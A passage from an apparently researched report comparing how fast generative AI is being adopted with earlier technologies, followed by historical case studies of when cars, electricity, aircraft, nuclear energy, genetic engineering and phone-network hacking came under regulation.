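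ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

For a technology invented in 2025, 205 years after 1820, the natural logarithm of the lag is 4.350 − 2.276, or about 2.07, so the lag is e^2.07, or about 8 years. The study includes several other fitted lines, which give quite different lags when extended to 2025.

| Estimates used to fit the line | Calculation for 2025 | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
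| All | 4.350 − 0.0111 × 205 | 8.0 |
| Inventions before 1990 | 4.255 − 0.00923 × 205 | 10.6 |
| Inventions after 1990 | 11.96 − 0.0570 × 205 | 1.3 |
| Advanced economies, all years | 3.673 − 0.00678 × 205 | 9.8 |
| Developing economies, all years | 4.538 − 0.0122 × 205 | 7.7 |

The sixfold difference between 8 years and 1.3 years comes entirely from the choice of line. On the first line, lags halve for every 62 years of later invention, and on the post-1990 line they halve for every 12. The steeper line is based on 90 estimates for only three technologies, all of them mobile networks. Operators could build each new generation partly on the sites and customers of the one before, so the line may describe upgrades to an existing system better than it describes new inventions.

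In the longer series, the separate lines for rich and poor countries cross at inventions of about 1980. For inventions of 2025, they therefore imply that advanced economies would wait two years longer than developing ones, which nothing in the history suggests. The lines summarize the past reasonably well, but they aren't reliable forecasts so far beyond the data.

Both answers are too long for generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of its traffic at launch and only about 25% a month later. By mid-2023 ChatGPT alone had roughly 500 million users a month. The arrival lag is close to zero in most countries for a service that anyone with a browser can open, or a program that anyone can download. How much people will do with it once they have it remains uncertain, and economists often turn to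 the history of electric motors for guidance.

### Why electric motors took so long to pay

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David published *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which compared computers with the dynamos that supplied factories and cities with electricity. American businesses had bought many computers by then, with little visible effect on productivity. David thought observers in 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, could have said the same of electricity. Around that date only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

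A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners often used each electric motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. This arrangement, known as group drive, left most of the factory as it was and brought modest gains. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order the work required and no longer needed a building designed around shafts.

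But that meant designing a new factory, and many owners had old ones that still worked. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, says electricity took about two decades from 1899 to provide half of factory power, and its effect on manufacturing productivity arrived in the early 1920s. This was some forty years after the first power stations. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, also says unit drive became dominant in the 1920s.

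David's account explains how a technology can be clearly useful and still take a generation to affect the economy. But it doesn't imply a fixed delay, because the delay depended on how long factories lasted and how much of them had to change, and both could be very different for software.

### How many people use AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the most useful surveys for comparing AI with earlier technologies. Since 2024, they have asked Americans about their use of generative AI. Each quarter they survey about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 through an online panel and weight the answers to match the national population. Employed people answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a similar one about use outside work. Those without a job answer a single question about any use.

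*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows that the share of people who use generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that the share of employed people who use it for their job rose from 33.3% to 45.2% over the same period. Neither series measures how often people use it. Poleg, who tracks the same survey, puts the share of employed adults who used it for work in the past week at nearly four in ten.

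*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) borrowed the wording of its question about AI use at work from a government survey of October 1984, which asked: "Do you [directly] use a computer for your job?" In 1984, 25% of workers said yes. A February 2025 revision of the paper put the share using generative AI for their jobs in 2024 at 27%. Since 1984 was three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and 2024 was two years after the release of ChatGPT, the economists concluded that AI was spreading at work about as fast as the PC had. The version published in 2026 uses higher estimates and concludes that AI has spread faster than the PC at work, and faster than both the PC and the internet when use at home is included. Harvard Gazette (2024) gives the comparison figures as 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the PC after three.

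The comparison depends on counting from the first mass-market product. Fink and colleagues date the personal computer from 1973, which would make 1984 its eleventh year. Generative AI also had a faster start because ChatGPT has a free version and runs on equipment that most people already own, whereas in 1984 someone had to buy an expensive machine before a clerk could use a computer. Some of generative AI's speed is therefore due to the earlier spread of the PC, the internet and the smartphone, which took decades.

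On Griliches's measure, the same survey's rise from 44.6% to 61.8% in seven quarters implies a b of about 0.4 if everyone eventually uses generative AI. At that speed, going from 12% to 88% would take ten years. If the ceiling is 80% of adults, going from 12% to 88% of that ceiling would take about seven. But at a b of 0.4, going from 12% to 45% would take more than four years, and Americans did it in less than two after ChatGPT appeared. A single logistic curve does not capture both the fast early growth and the steadier growth since.

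Adoption is also uneven in other rich countries. CX Network reports figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that three quarters of students use generative AI, compared with 41.1% of people in work and 12.5% of retired and other inactive people.

### How many firms use it

Surveys of firms give much lower numbers. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses were using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. The survey is nationally representative and runs every two weeks, but results from before and after November 2025 are harder to compare because the Bureau broadened the question that month. It used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve,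 2026). Some of the increase across that change would therefore come from the new wording.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, counting every firm equally. Weighting firms by their number of employees raised the figure to 32%.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and, in a survey of senior leaders, firms employing 78% of the labour force had adopted it. The last figure is the strangest, because the Census Bureau's figure for nearly the same measure is 32%. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve's explanations include differences in the questions, in what respondents know about their own firm, and in how much use they think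 is worth mentioning. Some executives may also say yes because it sounds better. Until the surveys agree more closely, claims that most or few companies use AI will mostly reflect the choice of survey.

A larger share of workers than of firms report using AI, which is less puzzling because an employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone, and a manager may not know about it or may not regard it as the firm's technology. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, found a loosely similar split across countries. Poor countries have caught up strongly in technologies that people consume, such as vaccines, but more slowly in technologies that firms use in production.

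### Slow or rapid diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI models, the development of useful products, and adoption. They argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and organizations change their habits, rules and ways of working, so the economic effects of AI will probably take decades, as those of electricity did. They also object to headline adoption figures, which count someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who uses it all day.

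The surveys support this last point. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but no task is done with AI by more than 70% of the people who do it. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least half of workers use it for fewer than 3% of tasks. Similarly, Iowa's farmers first tried hybrid corn on a small part of their land.

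People who expect rapid diffusion reply that AI needs much less rebuilding than the electric motor, which required factory owners to replace their buildings. An AI agent can often work with the software an office already has, and it may be able to do some of the reorganizing as well. Bick and colleagues found some support for the idea that use will deepen. Experienced users apply generative AI to more tasks, and people whose jobs include tasks well suited to it are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. This pattern would make sense if the main obstacle is learning to use the tool, which people have to do only once. But it could also arise because enthusiasts both start earlier and use AI for more things.

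David's figures for the share of factory power that came from electric motors are roughly comparable to the share of work hours in which people use AI. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put the AI share at between 1 and 7% in late 2024, with reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours. Generative AI reached this level about two years after ChatGPT, while electric motors were still below 5% about two decades after the first power stations. Shallow use of AI has therefore spread much faster than electricity's did. The main disagreement is whether the next stage, in which workplaces change to suit the technology, will also go faster. Surveys cannot show this yet, because electricity's large gains came only after factories had changed.

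In the Census Bureau's working paper, firms expected the share using AI to rise from 18% to 22% in six months. At that rate, half of firms would use AI about four years after the share was 18%, which is slower than chatbots spread but much faster than electric motors did. By early May the share had not passed 20%, although the six months were not yet over.

Expert forecasts offer limited help in estimating how quickly AI will spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The report attributes the later date partly to the time needed for deployment, but the survey asked respondents to consider whether full automation would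 be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The 69-year gap is therefore not an estimate of how long diffusion will take. Much of it probably arises because people answer questions about tasks differently from questions about occupations.

The dispute matters for the timing of regulation because a governance lag may start from wide use. If wide use means that half of working-age Americans use generative AI for something, it began in the second quarter of 2025, when the share reached 51.9%, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. If it means that half of firms use AI, it had not begun by May 2026, according to the Census Bureau. If it means that half of the labour force works at firms that use AI, it had begun by late 2025 according to the survey of executives, but not according to the Census Bureau's figure of 32%. These surveys cover AI in general, so they cannot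 show whether or when agents came into wide use. The early evidence on agents consists mainly of downloads and other traces that users leave online.

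## Case histories of physical technologies: cars, electricity, aircraft, nuclear energy and genetic engineering

Governments regulated cars too early in some places and too late in others. Britain restricted them before anyone had built one that ran on petrol, while the United States let manufacturers design them much as they liked for about seventy years.

### Cars

When Karl Benz built a working petrol car in Germany in 1885, Britain already had a law that applied to such vehicles. Parliament had begun regulating "locomotives" on ordinary roads in 1861, when the word meant steam engines that hauled loads or carried passengers. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited them to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns, and required someone to walk ahead of each one with a red flag.

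Parliament passed these laws to protect the railways from steam coaches, according to *The growth of motor traffic* in the 1963 British planning study *Traffic in Towns*. But Nicholson (1982) found in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81* that the number of road steamers at first grew faster under the early legislation, which gave them legal recognition and freed them from discriminatory tolls.

Many accounts blame the 1865 Act for Britain's late start in making cars, and the dates partly support this. The first car on British roads was a Benz imported in 1888, according to Traffic in Towns. In France, the engineers René Panhard and Émile Levassor acquired the rights to Gottlieb Daimler's engine patents in 1889 and switched their factory to making cars. Britain's first car manufacturing group did not register until November 1895. A year later, a new Act exempted light vehicles from the old restrictions,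 and by 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles.

As Motor Sport points out, Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, so no law required a car to follow one. But someone still had to walk ahead, and the speed limits remained. A car that could go no faster than a pedestrian had little to offer a buyer.

Comparing countries is a better test of the Act's effect. Germany had the inventors and no comparable law, yet a count of car makers from 1895 to 1904 lists only 94 there, against 334 in Britain and 322 in France. British firms therefore entered the industry readily once they expected the law to change. In 1913, 17 years after the change, they still produced fewer cars than the French. Economic historians have suggested other causes. Cheap coal and good steam engines gave British engineers less reason to work on petrol engines, and large engineering firms were reluctant to take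 up cars. The Act probably delayed Britain by some years between 1888 and 1896, but it can't explain why the country remained behind for so long afterwards.

This regulatory delay was accidental. Parliament had written a rule about steam engines in words broad enough to cover petrol cars too, which is one of the problems Bennett Moses describes. Sir David Salomons, an engineer who owned a car, helped to organize a lobby for an exemption, and Parliament granted it within about a year. The Motor Car Act of 1903 added registration and driving licences, though drivers did not have to take a test until the 1930s.

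American legislators also started with drivers and roads. Connecticut passed the first state speed limit for cars in 1901, and other states added registration, licences and traffic rules, but almost nobody regulated the car itself. More than half of American families owned a car by the end of the 1920s, and by 1965 about 47,000 people a year were dying on the roads. Engineers had known for at least a decade that seat belts and a less rigid steering column would save some of those people.

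The politics of car safety changed in 1965 and 1966. The lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed manufacturers for dangerous designs, and General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life. The company's president had to apologize before a Senate committee in March 1966. By September, Congress had passed a law directing the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles, and the first standards took effect in January 1968. Laws requiring people to wear seat belts came separately, and at very different times in different countries.

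Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to 3.3 in 1980. The Act surely caused some of this fall, but the rate had already been falling in most years since 1921, when it was about 24, and better roads and hospitals would have saved some lives anyway.

### Electricity

Insurers set rules for electric wiring before most legislators did. Thomas Edison showed his light bulb to the public at the end of 1879, and New York had arc lamps on Broadway a year later. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued rules for electrical installations, about a year before Edison opened his first power station in the city. In Britain, a society of telegraph engineers and electricians published wiring rules in 1882.

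Insurers charged less to cover buildings that followed the electrical rules. This was effective because few owners of factories or office blocks would risk going without fire insurance. In 1897 insurers, engineers and other trades agreed on a single National Electrical Code, and the next year Underwriters' Laboratories published a list of approved fittings. American cities and states later wrote the code into law. Barnstormers in the 1920s, by contrast, could ignore the register of pilots kept by the same laboratory.

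Early electricity laws either dealt with ownership or had little effect. Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let local authorities buy out an electric company after 21 years. Investors blamed this rule for the industry's slow growth, and Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. New York State passed a law in 1884 requiring companies in its largest cities to put their wires underground, but the companies largely ignored it.

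In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of wires above a busy Manhattan street. The mayor ordered unsafe wires cut down. The electric companies won a court injunction but lost it in December, and city crews then removed the wires. Much of the city's electric lighting was briefly off, and New Yorkers celebrated the New Year largely by candlelight and gaslight. The first rule dated from 1884, but 1889 is the better date for the start of working regulation.

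Businesses tried to profit from public alarm about electricity. Edison, who sold direct current, called for a ban on his competitors' alternating current. He also opposed burying the high-voltage wires, arguing that this would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and offices. Gas companies encouraged people to fear electricity, although gas lamps caused more fires and deaths. Neither campaign stopped the competition for long, but both made it harder for the public to learn what the danger was. Burying the wires or insulating them properly would have removed most of the danger with either kind of current.

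American state commissions with power over electricity prices and service spread mainly after 1907, when New York and Wisconsin set theirs up. Half of American homes had electricity by the mid-1920s. In Britain, government control helped electricity spread. The country had many small local suppliers with incompatible systems, and its power cost more than America's. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926 to build a national grid, and within about nine years Britain had caught up with the best American practice.

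### Aircraft: shared designs, then patents

Before 1903, most aviation experimenters in Europe and America shared their findings through journals, clubs, letters and visits. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) compares this to open-source software, whose developers copy and improve one another's work. Inventors took out hundreds of aeronautical patents before 1900, but people treated them as publications rather than property claims.

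Few of these inventors wrote about starting a business. *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (Meyer, 2025) reports that they cared about solving the problem and hoped for credit if they helped. Lawrence Hargrave, who experimented with kites in Australia, and Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian who flew in Paris, refused on principle to patent their aeronautical work.

The Wright brothers learned from this shared work, including that of the glider pilots of the 1890s, before they began working in secret to protect their own work. Others kept moving in the same direction despite this secrecy, and the shift in patents from balloons towards fixed wings was sharpest between 1903 and 1905, before the Wrights' success was widely known.

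The public flights drew many new people and companies into aviation. Aeronautical patent applications more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910, and new aircraft companies appeared across the industrialized world in 1908. Meyer's data cover some 14,000 patents, including repeat filings of the same invention in several countries, so the counts overstate the number of new ideas. Most people who joined the field between 1908 and 1910 seem to have filed a patent or two and then left. Companies owned roughly 5% of the patents at the start of the period, 10% by 1914 and a quarter during the First World War. By then flying was an industry, and the open sharing that preceded it had largely ended.

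Courts did far more than legislatures to shape the early American aircraft industry. *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015) recounts that the Wrights' patent covered every known way of keeping an aeroplane level from side to side. Their rival Glenn Curtiss tried to get around it by using wing flaps instead of twisting the whole wing, as the Wrights did. An appeal court ruled in 1914 that the flaps infringed the patent, and the Wright company demanded $1,000 for every aircraft made in the United States. German courts threw out the Wrights' German patent because someone had published the basic idea before the patent was approved. In France the case was still unresolved when the patent expired in 1917.

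American factories built 49 aircraft in 1914, far fewer than the leading European powers built. Under pressure from the government, which needed aircraft for the war, the manufacturers agreed in 1917 to pool their patents. Output reached 14,000 in 1918, though no American-designed fighter saw combat.

Whether the patents held the industry back is disputed. Katznelson and Howells argue in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015) that government officials invented the problem, and that manufacturers faced no patent barrier in a market made up mostly of government orders. An Oxford University Press summary of their case (2014) adds that the Wrights licensed their patent and never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing. Patent Progress, a blog that favours patent reform, replied with *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015), disputing one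 of their main factual claims.

The patent lawsuits may not explain why American aircraft output was low in 1914, because the American military was buying very few aircraft. Mowery mentions both causes without separating their effects. Meyer found no clear sign that the lawsuits made American patenting differ from patenting elsewhere. A charge of a thousand dollars an aircraft must have deterred some people, but there is little evidence that it crippled the industry. European armies' much larger orders could account for most of the gap between American and European output.

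### Aircraft: an industry asks for a law

Towns and states had begun to regulate flying almost as soon as they heard of it. Smithsonian magazine reports that the city attorney who drafted Kissimmee's 1908 aviation ordinance had just returned from Paris, where he had seen aircraft flying near buildings. But a pilot could cross several states in a day, and people who wanted aviation law generally wanted federal law. In 1919 President Wilson proposed that the Commerce Department license pilots and inspect aircraft, but Congress took no action, according to the chronology *FAA History*.

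European governments and their allies signed a convention on air navigation in 1919, but the United States stayed out because of the agreement's ties to the League of Nations. American pilots still had to meet foreign requirements when they flew into Canada. Seyer (2014), in *Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System*, argues that this "techno-regulatory peer pressure" led American lawmakers to accept the convention's principles without joining it.

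The end of the First World War left thousands of surplus military aircraft, which anyone with a few hundred dollars could buy. Barnstormers flew them from farm to farm, performing stunts and selling rides. One local pilot drowned out a speech by President Harding by circling over the crowd. University of Kansas' *‘Sovereign Skies’ details America’s battle to enact civil aviation policy* (2021) describes how he was able to ignore official requests to stay away because no federal law stopped him. Two weeks later the same plane crashed and killed his passenger.

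TIME reported figures for 1922 from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, a trade association that represented established aviation companies. About 1,200 civilian aircraft were flying, half of them run by these companies. The companies had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. The "gypsy" pilots who flew the rest had 122 accidents, which injured 100. With about 600 aircraft in each group, that is about one accident for every five gypsy planes and one for every fifty company planes. The association may have favored its members, and the figures don't include how many hours each group flew, but these problems probably don't account for all of a tenfold difference. In 1923, barnstorming accidents killed 85 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

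The association wanted Congress to act because passengers could not tell a sound aircraft from a bad one, so every crash by a careless pilot hurt the careful firms too. Airlines also needed services that a federal agency could provide, such as lit airways for night flying, and they could not get liability insurance. Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". He lobbied for a federal aviation bureau from 1922 (Legal History Blog, 2022).

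According to Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, that was not quite accurate. Manufacturers distrusted one another, and the aviation lobby often couldn't agree on what to ask for. Several bills failed. Many politicians still suspected an "aviation trust" of wasting public money during the war, while defenders of states' rights opposed federal control of flights within a single state. Hoover mishandled one draft and alienated influential congressmen. Industry support was therefore not enough to get a law passed, even with a cabinet secretary behind it.

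Two events in 1925 ended the deadlock. The Kelly Act opened airmail routes to private contractors, which drew large investors into aviation and gave them a reason to want reliable rules. Then General Billy Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, accused the government of criminal neglect after a naval airship crashed. President Coolidge had him court-martialled and asked an old friend, the banker Dwight Morrow, to lead an inquiry. Morrow's board heard 99 witnesses and published its report little more than a month after it first met. Coolidge, who had mostly left aviation to others, now told congressional leaders that he wanted a law to carry out only the board's recommendations.

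The Senate passed a bill in December 1925 and the House passed a stronger one in April 1926. The main difference was whether federal officials could regulate flights that stayed within one state. Under the compromise, federal officials licensed only aircraft and pilots in interstate or foreign commerce, but everyone who used the federal airways had to obey the same traffic rules. Congress left airports to local government, much as it had left docks to the ports. U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act* (1926) put encouraging aviation ahead of regulating it, as in its full title, "An Act To encourage and regulate the use of aircraft in commerce".

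The first regulations gave existing operators time to adjust. Owners, pilots and mechanics had until 1 May 1927 to apply for licences, and those who did could carry on as before until July. Anyone who didn't apply faced a $500 fine, about the price of an old military plane. By January 1929, beacons lit the whole airway across the country, and the government was testing radio beams that let pilots hear whether they were on course.

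The number of civil aircraft built in the United States doubled between 1926 and 1927 and more than doubled again the next year. Investment in the industry rose from $15 million in 1926 to over $250 million in 1929. Mowery attributes this growth to the general boom, the new airmail contracts and Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic. The figures are also consistent with the view that the Act's rules helped the industry by making it respectable, but nobody knows how much the Act contributed.

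The law more clearly hurt barnstormers, who could hardly keep their ageing planes up to the new standards and were banned from performing some of their stunts. The established companies had asked for the law, and it removed competitors who were cheaper and more dangerous.

Regulators also grew close to the larger firms. William MacCracken ran the new Aeronautics Branch until 1929. In 1930 he helped the postmaster general conduct meetings at which three big airlines won most of the airmail contracts. Smaller operators complained, a Senate committee investigated, and the government cancelled the contracts in 1934. The Branch also had to investigate crashes that its own beacons or inspectors might have helped to cause. Congress moved regulation of civil aviation to a separate agency in 1938.

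That agency, soon known as the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and routes until 1978. Regulated airlines could not compete on price, so they competed by buying new aircraft. Interstate carriers adopted jets and pressurized cabins sooner than the airlines that flew only within California, which the board did not regulate. But passengers paid for this, and in 1977 government auditors estimated that deregulation would save them between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion a year.

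### Nuclear energy

Governments built the nuclear industry, so they did not have to catch up with it. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. Physicists in Chicago started the first reactor on 2 December 1942, as part of the secret American project to build an atomic bomb. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, destroyed Hiroshima with another on 6 August and bombed Nagasaki on 9 August. Most members of Congress had not known about the project until then.

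President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. It made the government the owner of all fissionable material and barred private companies from owning the plants that produced it. Information about these materials and weapons was secret from the moment anyone created it. Congress argued mainly over who in the government should be in charge. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb lobbied against a bill they thought would give the army too much power. The final law created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over in January 1947.

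Domestic control of nuclear energy was quick because the government already owned the laboratories, the factories and the uranium. It didn't have to find unknown users, and no companies stood to lose an existing business. After the bomb, everyone also understood the danger. None of this was true of aviation in 1919, when the users were scattered and the worst accidents killed a few people at a time.

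The Act delayed civilian nuclear power. American companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954, and the country's first large civilian plant started up in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission then had to both promote nuclear power and judge its safety, much as the Aeronautics Branch had with flying. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

International control took much longer. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk, and no higher authority could impose a settlement. States had agreed on rules for flying in 1919 because their aircraft could not easily cross borders without them,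 but a state that accepted limits on the bomb might lose a war to one that cheated.

The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The agency was meant to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they did not divert it to weapons. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, rejects the simple account that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. Some of the founders of nuclear diplomacy thought its spread was inevitable. Eisenhower's plan was also a bid for American leadership, and it drew attention to the peaceful uses of the atom while the United States kept making bombs. States chose the controls they were willing to accept, although tighter ones were available.

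The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and had to accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. Only ten states have ever had nuclear weapons, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

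The treaty probably explains some of the difference, though Kennedy was giving a warning, and people tend to choose high numbers when they warn others. American and Soviet promises to defend their allies gave many countries less reason to build a bomb. Vermeer thinks Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of weapons, although it also produced much of the inspection system that later slowed that spread.

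### Genetic engineering

Biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. The next year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy a gene from another species as they multiplied, which made the method practical for many laboratories.

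The researchers themselves were the first to call for restraint. Berg had planned to put his combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but held off after colleagues pointed out that the monkey virus could cause tumours in rodents. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

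About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The riskier ones would need sealed laboratories. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments would have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines.

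These guidelines came only four years after Berg's experiment and before the technique had harmed anyone, so the lag cannot be measured from a first known harm. The case goes against the idea that people can't control a technology until they have seen its effects, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Only a modest number of laboratories could do the work, and many of the scientists knew one another and depended on the same funders. They lost little by waiting a year and had a strong interest in acting before Congress did.

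The guidelines were also weaker than a law. They applied to institutions that took NIH money, and the main penalty was losing that money. Companies could follow them voluntarily. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed the first American law on the subject after Harvard's plans for a new laboratory alarmed residents. The city council called for a pause in the summer of 1976, and its ordinance of February 1977 applied the NIH rules to every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it. Congress considered several bills and passed none. In Britain, regulations of 1978 required anyone doing such work to notify the authorities.

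The organizers of the Asilomar meeting left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans because they wanted an agreement on laboratory safety and doubted they could get one that covered everything. The meeting also did little to address commercial uses, patents or the release of altered organisms on farms, and almost nobody outside science had a say.

Some of these omissions mattered more than the risks the scientists discussed. Further experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria were safer than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines from the late 1970s. But the Soviet Union, which had signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, built a secret programme in the following years that applied genetic engineering to such weapons. In the 1990s, Europe and America disagreed over genetically modified crops. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced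 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.

Collingridge's dilemma partly held. The scientists acted early and dealt with the harm they could foresee, an accident in their own laboratories. But they also chose rules that were easy to revise, as Collingridge advised. When the danger turned out to be smaller than feared, officials loosened the controls within a few years. Britain, by contrast, did not free cars from a law about steam engines until 1896.

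### The dates side by side

Each lag below is the year of the event minus the year of the first demonstration. The measure of wide use differs by technology. The electricity row uses New York's rules. The row on American cars dates the working regime from the first federal law on vehicle design, although states had licensed drivers long before.

| Technology | First demonstration | Wide use | First rule | Working regime | Years to first rule | Years to regime |
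|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Britain | 1885 | About 1970, half of households | 1861 | 1903 | −24 | 18 |
| Cars, United States | 1885 | Late 1920s, half of families | 1901 | 1966 | 16 | 81 |
| Electric light, New York | 1879 | Mid-1920s, half of US homes | 1884 | 1889 | 5 | 10 |
| Aircraft, United States | 1903 | By 1977, most adults had flown | 1908 | 1926 | 5 | 23 |
| Nuclear reactors, United States | 1942 | 1977, a tenth of electricity | 1946 | 1947 | 4 | 5 |
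| Nuclear technology, international | 1942 | As above | 1957 | 1970 | 15 | 28 |
| Genetic engineering, United States | 1972 | 2000, half of soybean land | 1976 | 1976, for NIH-funded work | 4 | 4 |

In every row of the table, the first rule came before wide use, and only the American car was widely used before it had a working regulatory regime. These cases count against the view that law always arrives after a technology is everywhere. They count less strongly against Ogburn's theory, which was about protective rules, because several of these early laws protected hardly anyone. For example, the wires in New York stayed where they were for five years after the state's 1884 law.

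Nuclear energy and genetic engineering in the United States had the shortest waits for a working regime. Both depended heavily on government money and on specialists in a limited number of laboratories, and either fact might explain the speed. They are also the two newest technologies in the table, so perhaps governments had become quicker to regulate. These possible causes occur together, so seven rows are too few to separate them.

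Nobody can rerun a single history to test what caused a rule. Accidents came before the wiring clearance of 1889 and the Air Commerce Act of 1926, but accidents did not always lead quickly to rules. Barnstormers had been crashing for years before 1926, and TIME described federal action as "long urged and indefinitely delayed" when it reported the 1922 figures. American drivers died in far greater numbers for decades without a federal standard for their cars. Accidents may be necessary in some cases, but the timing also depended on a court-martial, a company's private detectives and other events that nobody could have predicted from a theory of regulation.

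## Case histories of software that anyone could copy: hacking tools, encryption and file sharing

Nobody can take a program out of use once thousands of people have copied it, whereas city crews could cut down New York's dangerous wires and federal inspectors could ground an unsafe aeroplane. The program's author may be a single student or hobbyist. People who wanted to control such programs could take action against the author, whoever distributed copies, the operator of a server the program relied on, or the users. Sometimes they could also fix the weakness the program exploited.

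### Telephone and computer intrusion

Hobbyists known as "phone phreaks" were breaking into the American telephone network before most computers were networked. They explored the system for fun, and some used what they learned to make free calls. They started in the late 1950s and were most active about a decade later, according to the website History of Phone Phreaking.

Their best-known tool was the blue box, which worked because AT&T sent its control signals down the same line as the caller's voice. A caller dialled a free number, then played a 2,600-hertz tone, which made the equipment at the far end behave as if the line were idle. The box could then play the tones operators used for dialling, and the call went through without charge.

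The blue box was a physical device, but the information needed to build one spread much as software does. AT&T engineers had published the tones in technical journals. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum withheld the codes when he wrote about blue boxes for Esquire in 1971. He recalls in Nieman Storyboard's *Annotation Tuesday! Ron Rosenbaum and “The Secrets of the Little Blue Box”* that Steve Wozniak and Steve Jobs, who later founded Apple, found the codes in an engineering journal and built a box anyway.

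AT&T tried to catch blue box users. Its Greenstar project tapped some 33 million calls, according to Exploding the Phone's *News, Updates, and Events*, a page promoting a history of the phreaks. Making free calls was already illegal under fraud laws, so prosecutors did not need a new law, but only a few phreaks went to prison. AT&T eventually made the blue box useless by moving its control signals to a separate channel that callers could not reach. It began the move in 1976, but replacing the old equipment took many years.

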